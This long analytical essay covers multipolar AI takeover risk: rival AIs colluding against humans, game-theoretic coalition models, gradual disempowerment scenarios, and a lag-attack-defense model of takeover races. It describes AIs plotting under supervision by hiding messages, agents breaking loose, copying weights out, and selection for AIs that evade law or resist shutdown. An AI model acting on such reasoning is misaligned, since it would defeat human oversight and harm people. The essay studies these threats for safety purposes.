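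Asked what evidence would change his preference, Naam said he would have to believe that an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". This is a reasonable test, but people who disagree with him will say that it has already been met or that it will be met only when it is too late to act. A model's power depends on what surrounds it, so a model that is harmless among strong rivals could be deadly among weak ones. The test also doesn't cover several models that become dangerous together.

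His historical evidence applies best to people who use AI to seize power. Dictators need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and plural societies resist them partly because those people can refuse to cooperate. An AI that could do those people's work would not need their consent. Other AIs might refuse in their place, but there are no historical examples of that.

It is also unclear whether a world of many widely available AIs is coming. *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that models become more intelligent mainly by using more data, computing power and electricity. Computers became smaller and more widespread after the 1970s, whereas AI is moving into ever larger data centers. The essay adds that the United States is falling behind on open-weight models and that closed models face growing restrictions. Competition among a few giant companies could continue despite these trends and might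 still keep a rogue AI in check, but it would fall well short of the broad access Naam envisions.

### War and other dangers

The most serious danger that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede is war among the AIs. Even if many of the AIs are aligned, a long war that no side can win might kill human civilians. They accept that if such wars were likely enough, humanity might do better to take the one-time risk of a single AI, but they tentatively judge that humanity would not do better that way.

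One thought experiment illustrates how much war would make many competing AIs more dangerous than a single AI. It assumes that a single AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned and that humanity survives only if it is. Suppose instead that many AIs keep one another in check but fight wars that carry a 5 percent chance of human extinction each year. Humanity's chance of survival then falls below 10 percent after about 45 years. If the annual risk is 0.5 percent, that takes about 460 years, which leaves much more time to negotiate a peace or build safer AIs.

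*Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists dangers other than war: the spread of biological and cyber weapons to many actors, the constant risk that some AI will attempt a takeover, and situations in which everyone ends up worse off by pursuing their own interest. Competition could also weaken the aligned minority. An AI that spends part of its resources on human welfare has less left for growth than one that spends nothing on it, and after enough years it may control very little.

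Wu concedes that many AIs, like a single AI, could enslave people and later let them die out, but he thinks extermination is far less likely when rivals can interfere. Strong defenses would not necessarily end the threat, because if no AI can disable another, an aligned AI can't remove a misaligned one, and people have to live alongside it for as long as the balance lasts.

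## The view that rival AIs side with each other against humans

On the third view, misaligned AIs with different goals would compete fiercely but would still rather partner with each other than with humans. They might disagree about how to divide the world, but humans would get little or nothing in any division they agreed on.

### The argument from communication

Some people hope to use rivalry among AIs deliberately. A developer that can't tell whether its AIs are trustworthy could have them watch one another and reward any that reports a plot. If the AIs have unrelated goals, they owe each other no loyalty, and each should be willing to betray the rest. The case against this plan has four premises:

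1. Several AIs far outmatch humans, have goals that conflict with ours and with each other's, and want resources that humans hold.
2. These AIs can communicate with one another faster and more precisely than with humans, or than humans can among themselves.
3. Parties that bargain more often have more chances to protect their interests, so the terms gradually shift in their favor.
4. Each AI gains more from dividing the human share with its rivals than from helping humans keep it.

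Imagine a tribe whose land attracts two industrial nations. The nations are old enemies and have no quarrel with the tribe, so its leader secretly offers each one help in finding minerals and trapping the other. Either would gain by accepting. But the nations' diplomats meet far more often than either side meets the leader, and they share a history he knows nothing about. One side hints at the tribe's offer to win a point in another negotiation. The other becomes suspicious, which makes a trap harder to set and the offer less valuable. Once both know about the scheme, the threatened nation can offer its rival more than the tribe can, perhaps through a concession in a trade treaty the leader has never heard of. The nations then divide the tribe's land between them, though they remain enemies.

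In the story, rival AIs could exclude a weaker party without being loyal to each other. They don't need exotic abilities such as reading each other's code, though these would strengthen the argument.

Premise 2 is open to doubt. The AI researcher Tom Davidson disputed it in the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a repost of Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's critique of the *AI 2027* scenario. Davidson pointed out that humans can make offers openly, and he expected AIs to communicate with each other at best as well as they do with humans. AIs that plot under supervision have to hide their messages, which slows them down. Developers can also keep an AI from remembering earlier requests, so that it assesses a hospital patient and then a building without knowing who asked or whether anyone is watching. However, companies increasingly want agents that work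 together for days, and the agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in 2026 were already coordinating in large groups.

Premise 3 has exceptions. Prosecutors and defense lawyers don't usually conspire against defendants, even though they share a jargon and deal with each other far more often than with any one defendant. But lawyers answer to a state that can punish them, and they couldn't overpower everyone else. AIs strong enough to take over wouldn't answer to any authority that could punish them.

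### What colonial history supports

Several historical episodes fit the story of the tribe. In 1884 and 1885, European powers and the United States met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. In 1900, eight countries sent troops to China to put down the Boxer uprising, though two of them, Russia and Japan, were at war with each other by 1904. When Britain made peace with the United States in 1783, it ceded land as far west as the Mississippi, including the homelands of Native nations that had fought on its side, in a treaty that did not mention those nations.

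Other episodes support the reply that colonial powers mostly fought each other, and that local peoples could do better by choosing the right side. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, made separate settlements with the French and the English in 1701 and used the rivalry between them to protect their independence for about half a century. Ethiopia bought rifles from several European countries, including Italy, and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British and French colonies. It gave up a lot of territory but was never colonized, partly because Britain and France each wanted to keep the other out. In 1896 the two countries agreed that neither would send troops into Siam's central river basin without the other's consent.

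The Haudenosaunee lost this leverage after Britain conquered French Canada in 1760. Britain no longer had to compete with France for Native support, and its commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut back the gifts that had helped maintain its alliances.

These cases show that bitter rivals can agree to exclude a weaker party, though they often spend decades competing for its help first. The weaker party did best while both rivals were strong and each needed something from it, such as soldiers, trade or a buffer against the other. Humans would start with more leverage than most colonized peoples had, because AIs run on chips and electricity that people produce. That advantage would last only until AIs could run the factories and power plants themselves.

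### Children, mice and hens

Yudkowsky and Soares think that setting AIs against each other would fail even if it worked at first. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, another page of their supplement, they imagine a few children who nominally govern a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths begin in warring factions, which benefits the children, who also use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who reports a plot. The arrangement lasts only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

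Yudkowsky and Soares argue that asking the AIs to help with alignment research would make matters worse. They compare it to asking sociopaths to complete a ritual that would make children rulers forever and leave the sociopaths a pittance. If humans get an aligned superintelligence, the misaligned AIs will never have another chance at power. Rivals that agree on nothing else would therefore share an interest in preventing this, and they would look hardest for a way to collude just before the work was finished.

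Whether a reward would persuade an AI to inform on the others depends on the size of the reward and the odds of a successful revolt. Suppose five AIs had a 30 percent chance of seizing everything together, would share it equally if they succeeded, and would get nothing if they failed. Each AI's expected share would be 6 percent. If humans reliably gave an informer 10 percent, informing would be the better choice as long as the revolt's chance of success was below 50 percent. An AI might accept much less than 10 percent if, like most people, it cared less about each additional gain. Rewards therefore work best early, when a revolt would probably fail, and become less effective as the AIs grow stronger.

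*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* describes a second imaginary city, this time to discuss property. Mice make all the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it. By law, they own most of the city, and the human residents are supposed to obey them. Yudkowsky and Soares say anyone could predict that the mice won't keep control, though nobody could say when the revolution would come.

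The mice are a good analogy for humans who have already lost all their leverage, but a less useful one for judging how humans would lose it, because no faction in the city could use a mouse's help. Humans can testify, cut off electricity, send soldiers and change their minds about whom to support. All of these might be useful to an AI that was losing to a rival.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the fear of being known as a thief would not necessarily stop AIs from taking human property, since nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his own barn. Two AIs could respect each other's property while taking ours, and neither would conclude that the other was untrustworthy. American law once made a similar distinction. In 1823, the Supreme Court ruled in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* that Native nations could occupy their land but not sell it to private buyers. Settlers' land titles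 remained secure for generations, although many rested on dispossession.

The best reply to this view is that AIs might one day need the same protection as humans. Societies don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people expect to be old one day. An AI can also expect to become obsolete, perhaps within months, when a more capable model arrives. If AIs agree that the strong may rob anyone too weak to resist, each of them could be the next victim. They could try to avoid this by protecting all AIs and no humans, but a future AI vastly more capable than today's models might not respect that distinction.

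### Why would an AI not choose humans?

In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Davidson argued that if even one group of AIs sided with humans, it could expose all the others. If a plot needs ten AIs and each independently has a 10 percent chance of informing on the others, the plot has a 35 percent chance of staying secret. With 30 AIs, the chance falls to 4 percent. But copies of one model would probably make the same choice, so a million copies might be no more likely to expose the plot than one.

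Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, supported offering AIs deals but doubted that deals could reliably prevent a takeover. He thought humans would eventually be unable to judge which AIs were misaligned, or whether a technical proposal would leave humans in charge. An informer's warning would help little if the accused AI could make an equally convincing accusation in return. Davidson answered that some evidence would be simple, such as proof that an AI had tried to copy its weights out of the company. He conceded that AIs might choose plots too complicated for an informer to explain, though this would limit their options.

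They also disagreed about how much humans would have to offer. Another commenter suggested that one of three misaligned AIs might help humanity defeat the other two in return for, say, 80 percent of the resources in the reachable universe. It would get about a third by conspiring with its rivals, so it should prefer the human offer unless that offer was less than about 42 percent as likely to be honored as the deal with its rivals. Finnveden doubted that humans would credibly offer so much, and noted that giving up that share would itself be a serious loss. Even if such an offer would prevent a takeover, he thought it less than 50 percent likely that humans would make one. Davidson replied that only a few people would have to agree to the offer, and that an AI with modest wants would need far less.

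Thane Ruthenis, who also took part in the discussion, thought any such bargain would be a sham. Humans could not verify or enforce an AI's promises, so the AI would betray them once they stopped being useful. Any tool it supplied for checking the deal would contain a hidden flaw. That is a reason for humans to distrust the AI, but an AI choosing a partner needs to know whether humans will keep their own promises. Davidson thought humans might have an advantage as partners because they can rely on legal institutions they are committed to upholding. An AI that is already lying and breaking the law gives fellow plotters less reason to trust it, and he compared such plotters to revolutionaries who turn on one another after they win.

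Other critics doubt that AIs would form one side. People have long-standing conflicts and would probably ally with different AIs instead of uniting against all of them. For example, an AI that escaped from an American company might find protection in North Korea. Future wars could be between groups that each include both humans and AIs. Any AIs that partly shared human values would have a further reason to ally with humans.

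Colonial wars often had mixed sides too, and the peace of 1783 shows why that might not be enough to protect humans. An alliance can give humans influence during a war without securing them a place in the settlement. The boundary between humans and AIs is also an obvious place for a coalition to stop eliminating others. If all the AIs but one joined humans to destroy the last one, each survivor might wonder whether it would be next, whereas if they all turned on humans, they could tell themselves that the purge was over. This would do little to reassure a weak AI that expected a stronger partner to turn on it afterwards.

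### A contest among two AIs and humans

Suppose AI X holds 40 percent of the world's power, AI Y holds 35 percent and humans hold 25 percent. Any party or coalition with more than half can defeat the rest. Any two of them together have more than half, so humans are just as useful to a potential partner as either AI, even though they are the weakest. The same is true if humans hold only 5 percent and the AIs are almost evenly matched.

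| X, Y and humans | X + Y | X + humans | Y + humans | Who can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 35, 25 | 75 | 65 | 60 | Any pair |
| 48, 47, 5 | 95 | 53 | 52 | Any pair |
| 60, 35, 5 | 95 | 65 | 40 | X alone |

In this example, human bargaining power stays the same, even as human strength shrinks, until X passes 50 percent. It then disappears because X no longer needs a partner.

While every pair can win, no division of the spoils is stable. Let *x*, *y* and *h* be the fractions that X, Y and humans receive, so that

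*x* + *y* + *h* = 1.

Each pair could take everything, so each must already be receiving everything if it is to have no reason to break away:

*x* + *y* ≥ 1, *x* + *h* ≥ 1 and *y* + *h* ≥ 1.

Adding these gives 2(*x* + *y* + *h*) ≥ 3. But the three fractions add up to 1, so the left side is 2 and the inequality cannot hold. Game theorists say such a game has an empty core.

Whoever is left out of a deal can always make one of its members a better offer. If two AIs, X and Y, agree to split everything equally, humans can offer Y 60 percent and keep 40. X would then get nothing, so it can offer humans 50 percent. Y can then offer X 60 percent, and so on.

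Once two parties make a binding deal, nobody else can lure either of them away with a better offer, so the first pair able to make one wins. Two AIs that could make a binding deal in seconds would have a large advantage over a government that needed weeks to approve a treaty. If nobody can make binding deals, humans can keep making new offers, at least until someone attacks.

A farsighted AI would also consider what happens after humans are defeated. If X and Y divide the humans' 25 points of power, X needs ten of them and Y needs 15 for each to reach 50. Any other split leaves one AI with more than half, able to take the rest. Y might be safer leaving humans in place as a counterweight to X. Real conflicts are less exact, since a side with 51 percent of the power can lose, but a weaker AI would still have reason to fear being left alone with a stronger one.

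Political scientists have studied the same problem among states. In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1990), every state tries to maximize a resource that also determines its strength in war, and no outside authority enforces agreements. In at least one version of the model, the balance of power protects every state, though Niou and Ordeshook compare the model to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. In *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, Wagner (1986) found that systems of two to five actors can be stable even when one actor's gain is always another's loss, and that a system of three is the most stable in one well-defined sense.

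Historical three-way contests are less reassuring. Motin compared three cases, including China's Three Kingdoms, and found that the two weakest powers tended strongly to ally against the strongest. With shares of 40, 35 and 25, that pattern would put Y on the human side. But he also concluded that systems of three great powers are more prone to devastating wars than systems with two or with many. When one of the three collapsed, the other two had a strong interest in seizing as many of its resources as they could. If humans collapsed first, even an AI that had been protecting them would have a reason to seize their resources.

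All of this assumes that humans can use the power they have. If they can use only part of it, Y and humans together may be unable to beat X. With shares of 40, 35 and 25 for X, Y and humans, Y is five points behind X, so humans have to use more than a fifth of their power for the two to beat X. If they use less than a fifth, X can defeat both of them together. With shares of 48, 47 and 5, the threshold is also a fifth, because Y is one point behind and humans have five.

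Humans could be left out of a deal because they are unreliable, even if they were strong enough to be useful allies. Suppose one AI, X, offers another, Y, half of everything, and Y thinks the deal has an 80 percent chance of holding. The offer is then worth 40 percent of everything to Y. If Y thinks a deal with humans has only a 50 percent chance of holding, because voters might reject it or officials might leak it, humans must offer 80 percent to match X. If Y thinks the chance is below 40 percent, even an offer of everything would not be enough.

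Humans may not act as one party either. Suppose their 25 points belong to two hostile states, one with 14 and the other with 11. X can win by allying with either state, while Y needs either X or both states. The two states may therefore compete for X's support, and whichever succeeds will share the victory with an AI that is nearly three times as strong as it is, or more.

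## The view that humans can lose power without any one AI winning

Humans could lose power even if no AI ever tried to seize it. People who hold this fourth view think preventing a single winner solves only part of the problem, because competition among many AIs could gradually push humans out of every important decision.

### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person, company or AI is responsible. In the first, competing technology companies sell software that studies a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them. It soon replaces some chief executives too, and firms that don't use it fall behind.

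The most automated firms make deals faster than anyone else and begin to trade heavily with one another. They include mining, construction, utility and robotic manufacturing companies, so together they can make almost anything without outside help. Critch calls this network the production web. Within a few years, most of its companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

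Few people object at this stage, because the web sells them many goods at very low prices. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow for them, so regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just appeasing them. Courts offer no remedy, because antitrust cases depend on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

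Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one variant, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules boom, and the strict ones have to relax their rules or fall behind. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same end whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than one member's. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one company's AI would not stop the production web. People would also have to reduce the competitive pressure behind it.

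Critch thinks this could happen quickly or slowly. In his fast version, automated trading organizations have deals with almost every major company within 150 days of the first one's launch. In the second year, three of them begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. When one pulls ahead, they agree to divide the planet to avoid a conflict. Armed drones have already visited some heads of state to encourage them to give up their nuclear weapons. This scenario is closer to a coalition seizing power than to nobody seizing it, so the slow version illustrates the fourth view better.

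The slow version has a gap, however, because the companies have owners who need oxygen. An AI chief executive that served those owners would presumably warn them about the threat to the oxygen supply and spend company money to protect it. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters that training tuned for productive business, which suggests that the AIs were somewhat misaligned from the start. The misalignment could begin small and grow. A board that reviews its AI's decisions every week is slower than one that reviews them every year, so each board might reduce its oversight while wishing that the others would stop reducing theirs. But if the story depends on misaligned AIs, better alignment would prevent much of the harm.

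### Christiano and the goals that are easy to measure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) explicitly assumes misalignment. It describes what he expects if people fail to build AIs that try to do what their operators want. The first half is about the gap between easily measured goals and other goals. An AI can test thousands of messages to learn which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't learn by trial and error whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants, because nobody can measure that quickly.

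People would therefore give AIs measurable stand-ins for what they care about, and these would gradually stop matching what people actually want. Companies told to maximize profit would manipulate customers and capture regulators. Police forces told to make people feel safe would hide their failures and suppress complaints. Investors would own more and more on paper, while their advisers manipulated them into thinking that their money was changing the world. People could correct such problems for a while, but eventually the corrections would also become too complicated for human reasoning, and AIs pursuing some other measurable target would take over making them.

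Christiano thinks there may be no moment at which people agree that things have gone wrong. Many would be getting richer, and experts would reasonably disagree about whether AIs were any worse than corrupt officials or ordinary shareholders. Some states might slow down but would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. He says the story assumes people have deployed AI widely, which is less likely the faster progress is. In a very fast takeoff, he expects the same problems to arise inside one AI lab instead of across the world.

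### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a more general mechanism that doesn't require AIs to seek power. They argue that economies and states serve human interests as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, through voting, strikes and boycotts, but mostly because institutions can't function without people. Workers receive about 60 percent of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it, so a company usually has to hire people or sell to them.

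States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments that needed skilled workers and motivated armies had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. If AIs replaced all these people, a government could live on taxes from AI profits, rely on automated police and stop protests before they grew. Elections might continue, but the government would risk much less by ignoring voters.

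The closest existing cases are rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or other resources. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have shared much of the oil money while giving citizens little say. These two countries instead support the argument by showing that people can be well provided for and still have little power. Norway is a counterexample, since it was already a democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969 and still is one. But Norway has always needed Norwegians to run its ministries, army and hospitals, so we can't learn from its experience what happens when a state needs hardly anyone.

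Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Culture could change too. An ideology that ruined its followers has usually died out with them, but one that AIs spread among themselves could survive without living humans.

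Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to protect people from the economy, or on voters to protect them from the state, can merely move the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government instead of on employers, but the government doesn't depend on them.

Humans could begin losing power while they still hold their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with independent AIs. If those teams outperform people working alone but their work reflects human values less faithfully, important work could increasingly diverge from what people want, even though a person approves all of it.

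### How competition could select for AIs that pursue power

Competition might also produce AIs that do seek power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that evolution generally favors selfish species and will probably favor selfish AIs too. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that new ones resemble old ones and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI models meet all three conditions, because companies train different models, base new ones on old ones and abandon those that perform badly.

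Humans can lose power this way without anyone intending it. An AI told to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, and may earn more for its owner. An AI that handles a company's payroll, orders and customer records is harder to switch off than one that does a single job, so AIs that make themselves indispensable tend to last longer.

Selection can be slow, though. Suppose influence-seeking AIs control 1 percent of all AI resources, and their holdings grow by 20 percent a year while everyone else's grow by 10 percent. They would control half after about 53 years. If both growth rates were ten times higher, it would take about 11 years.

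The outcome also depends on who selects the AIs. People turned wolves into dogs by keeping the tame ones, and as long as humans choose which AIs to buy and copy, honesty and obedience can be advantages. But an AI that only appears honest may sell just as well as one that is. And once AIs choose which other AIs to hire, human preferences could matter much less.

### Three ways for humans to lose power

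| What happens | Is there a takeover attempt? | Does "success given an attempt" include it? |
|---|---|---|
| One AI seizes power | Yes | Yes |
| A coalition of AIs seizes power | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody seizes power, but humans lose it through competition | No | No |

If humans lose power through competition among AI systems, the result can still be a takeover, because the systems may hold decisive power that humans can't take back. No AI has to attempt a takeover for this to happen, so rivals strong enough to defeat any such attempt might not prevent it.

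Let *p* be the probability that some AI attempts a takeover, *s* the probability of success given an attempt, and *g* the probability that humans lose power gradually if nobody seizes it. The total probability that humans lose power is then

*ps* + (1 − *ps*)*g*.

If *p* is 50 percent, *s* is 40 percent and *g* is 10 percent, the total is 28 percent. If rival AIs cut *s* to 20 percent, the total would fall to 19 percent. But if competition among them also doubled *g* to 20 percent, the total would return to 28 percent.

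The quantities also affect one another. In the second half of *What failure looks like*, military leaders issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. Gradual dependence on AI could raise *s* in this way, and a long decline in human influence could then end in a sudden takeover.

People can depend on AI without losing power. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. A government that lets an AI run its tax office keeps its power if it can still change the rules or replace the system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AIs.

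### Can owners stay in control?

The main critique from 2025, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, begins with the distribution of income. If humans and AIs both earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, cheap copying could push their wages down to roughly the cost of running an AI, and governments could tax them heavily. Competition doesn't require AIs to own anything, because a person can let an AI invest without supervision and still keep the profits. The critique therefore predicts that wealth will become extremely concentrated among a few humans, which would be terrible for most people but would not disempower everyone.

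The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), disputes the assumption that humans will own and control every AI. He expects that many people will make their AIs fully autonomous, and that AIs that must wait for human approval will lose to those that don't. This shows why owners might stop supervising their AIs, but not that they would give up their property. Christiano's investors are a more serious problem for the critique, because they keep their shares and still have no real influence.

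Owners might also fall behind because they spend money on themselves. Suppose everyone earns the same return, AIs reinvest 99 percent of their income, and human owners reinvest 95 percent. By the time the AIs' wealth has grown 10,000-fold, the humans' wealth has grown almost 7,000-fold, so it has fallen by less than a third relative to the AIs' wealth. If the humans reinvest only half their income, the relative fall is about 99 percent. Very rich owners could easily live on 5 percent of their income, but most people could not, and most own little capital to begin with.

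### Would aligned AIs warn people in time?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies could lose power if alignment were solved, since they would have truthful assistants to warn them and would be few enough to bargain with one another. The author guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite solved alignment are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. Critch is far more worried, and in a 2024 passage quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, he gave a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Both figures are personal judgments, and Critch's doesn't assume that alignment is solved.

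According to the critique, a gradual loss of power is most plausible if AIs are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power, and that situation may not last. Millions of AIs would be working on alignment for years. If they were trustworthy enough, they would probably fix the remaining flaws. If they were sabotaging the work, the danger would be an ordinary takeover.

The same author then tried to make the best case for the other side and found it more convincing than expected. The case is a scenario with about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models. Customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. Many come to believe that AIs deserve a growing share of the economy, partly because this belief justifies what they are already doing. Truthful AIs are still for sale, but most people don't want them, so their good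 advice changes very little.

### Can states limit the competition?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal for organizing AI agents into corporations, answers the worry about disempowerment with taxes and redistribution. It adds that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. But the mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* calls into question whether votes will still matter. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* concludes that states should pass such taxes now, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

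The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would stay passive for so long. He objects that the gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as political movements and open conflict. People also react to what they expect, as depositors do when they withdraw their money because they think a bank will fail. A backlash could therefore come well before AIs replace most workers, while strikes and elections still have power. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, though Jedlička claims only that more futures are possible, and some of them could be violent.

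A backlash in one country might not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some states give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. Mowshowitz thinks that limiting the use of AI would take even more coordination than pausing its development. There may also be little time to coordinate. He reports an estimate that the whole process of humans losing power could take only five to ten years, and he thinks the point of no return could come sooner.

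## How far ahead a leading AI could get

If the leading AI can strike before anyone else is ready, its rivals hardly affect its chance of success. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's draft offers a two-AI model, the lag-attack-defense model, for working out how long a lead that takes. They define an attack as anything that permanently disempowers a rival with no defense in place, and they assume that a finished defense protects its owner from every later attack.

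The takeoff time *T* drops out because it delays both AIs equally, and the leader wins if its attack time *A* is shorter than the lag *L* plus the follower's defense time *D*:

*A* < *L* + *D*.

A balance is possible only if an attack takes longer than the lag and the defense combined. This condition favors the attacker. If an attack and a defense take equally long, the follower loses however small the lag is, because it starts late. The follower also loses whenever the lag alone is longer than the attack, because the attack then comes before the follower's takeoff is over.

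### Putting probabilities on the race

Nobody knows how long any of this would take, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest two ways of working with guesses. The rougher one needs only the order of the three times. In their example, someone expects the lag to last months and attacks and defenses to take days, with a defense taking about half as long as an attack. This person sees a 90 percent chance that the lag is the longest of the three and a 2 percent chance that the defense is, and the leader wins in both cases. In the other 8 percent, the attack takes longest, but the leader still wins if the lag and defense together take longer than the attack. The leader's chance of winning is therefore at least 92 percent.

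The finer method gives each time a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean and a standard deviation. The leader's margin, *L* + *D* − *A*, then has a normal distribution too. If the three times are independent, its variance is the sum of their variances, and the leader wins if the margin is above zero. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two examples, with standard deviations in brackets here:

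| Lag | Attack | Defense | Probability that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | Almost 1 |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | About 0.003 |

With the short lag, the mean margin is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12, and its standard deviation is √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4. The leader would need a result 2.75 standard deviations better than expected, which happens about three times in a thousand.

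The leader's 0.3 percent chance depends heavily on the small standard deviations. Tripling all of them raises it to about 18 percent, and the real uncertainty about how fast a superhuman AI could prepare an attack is probably even greater. The example with the long lag barely changes, because a lag ten times as long as the attack leaves a lot of room for error. We can therefore be more confident that a long lead would be decisive than that a short one would be harmless.

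### Would the leader attack?

An AI that could win might still hold back. Let *V* be the value to the leader of a successful attack, *F* the value of a failed one, and *N* the value of leaving its rival alone. If *p* is its chance of success, attacking is the better choice when

*p* > (*N* − *F*)/(*V* − *F*).

If a leading AI values victory at 100, peace at 40 and failure at 30, it should attack whenever its chance of winning is above 14 percent. If retaliation or lost trade reduces the value of failure to zero, that chance must be above 40 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that leaders will almost always attack, and followers will almost always defend, unless failure carries a substantial penalty. Their conclusion follows from their guess that victory is worth far more than peace, and it would not hold for an AI with modest goals.

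The follower can also attack in this model, but it succeeds only if *L* + *A* < *D*, because the leader started its defense earlier. With a lag (*L*) of 25 days, an attack time (*A*) of 30 and a defense time (*D*) of 10, only the leader can win by attacking. An AI that thinks it is equally likely to be the leader or the follower therefore has at best a 50 percent chance of success, and it may lose everything if it neglects its own defense. Extra rivals also make an attack less attractive, because the attacker has to defeat all of them. An AI with an 80 percent chance of defeating each of four rivals has only a 41 percent chance of defeating all four, if the results are independent.

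For this reason, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend keeping AIs uncertain about their rivals' abilities and about who is ahead. Political scientists often say the opposite about states, because states that know each other's strength can settle a dispute without fighting. But settlements require bargaining, which the model leaves out. The recommendation would also be hard to follow, because companies advertise their benchmark scores, so an AI with internet access can easily learn roughly where it stands, at least among released models.

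### How speed affects the result

Takeoff may take longer for one AI than for the other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention one possible reason, that aligning an AI might make it slightly less capable. If the follower's takeoff took longer as a result, the extra time would add to its lag. A takeoff that took 20 percent longer would add 12 days to a two-month takeoff but almost five months to a two-year one. An aligned follower could therefore fall further behind in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

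Faster research would also shorten the time needed to prepare an attack. Imagine that, at today's speed, an attack takes a year of research and a defense takes four months, and that the lag is three months. The follower is ready after seven months and survives. If research becomes five times faster, the attack takes 2.4 months and the defense 0.8. With the lag still at three months, the follower now needs 3.8 months and loses. More generally, if research speeds up by a factor *s* and the lag stays fixed, the leader wins once

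*s* > (*A* − *D*)/*L*.

In this example the threshold is about 2.7.

The result changes if the lag also shrinks. At five times the speed, a three-month lag would become 0.6 months, and the follower would be ready after 1.4 months, well before the attack. When everything shrinks by the same factor, *s* cancels just as *T* did, so greater speed doesn't help the leader. Kokotajlo missed this in 2019 when he assumed that a lead would last just as long after research accelerated.

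Whether the lag shrinks depends on its cause. A follower that lacks ideas can find them sooner when research is faster, but one that is waiting for a data center, an export license or the public release of a model it wants to copy will wait about as long as before. The time needed for an attack also may not shrink much if the plan requires factories or robots that take months to build.

Speed matters for another reason if attacks don't simply succeed or fail on schedule. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest replacing the race with a formula from the economics of conflict, in which the leader's chance of winning is

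*C*₁^*m* / (*C*₁^*m* + *C*₂^*m*).

Here *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the computing power that the leader and follower spend on the conflict, and *m* measures how much an advantage in computing power matters. A leader that spends twice as much as the follower wins 67 percent of the time if *m* is 1 and 94 percent if *m* is 4. If a faster takeoff gives the leader a bigger advantage when the conflict starts, it raises the leader's chance of winning, as Bostrom supposed. It is an open question whether the formula or the race better describes conflict between AIs. Computer break-ins can resemble the race, since one unpatched hole may be enough, while a long struggle over hardware and territory would be closer to the formula.

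### How large the gaps are today

As Cotra observed, the best American companies have stayed within a few months of one another. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag of open-weight models more precisely, by counting the days each took to match a score that a proprietary model had already reached. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

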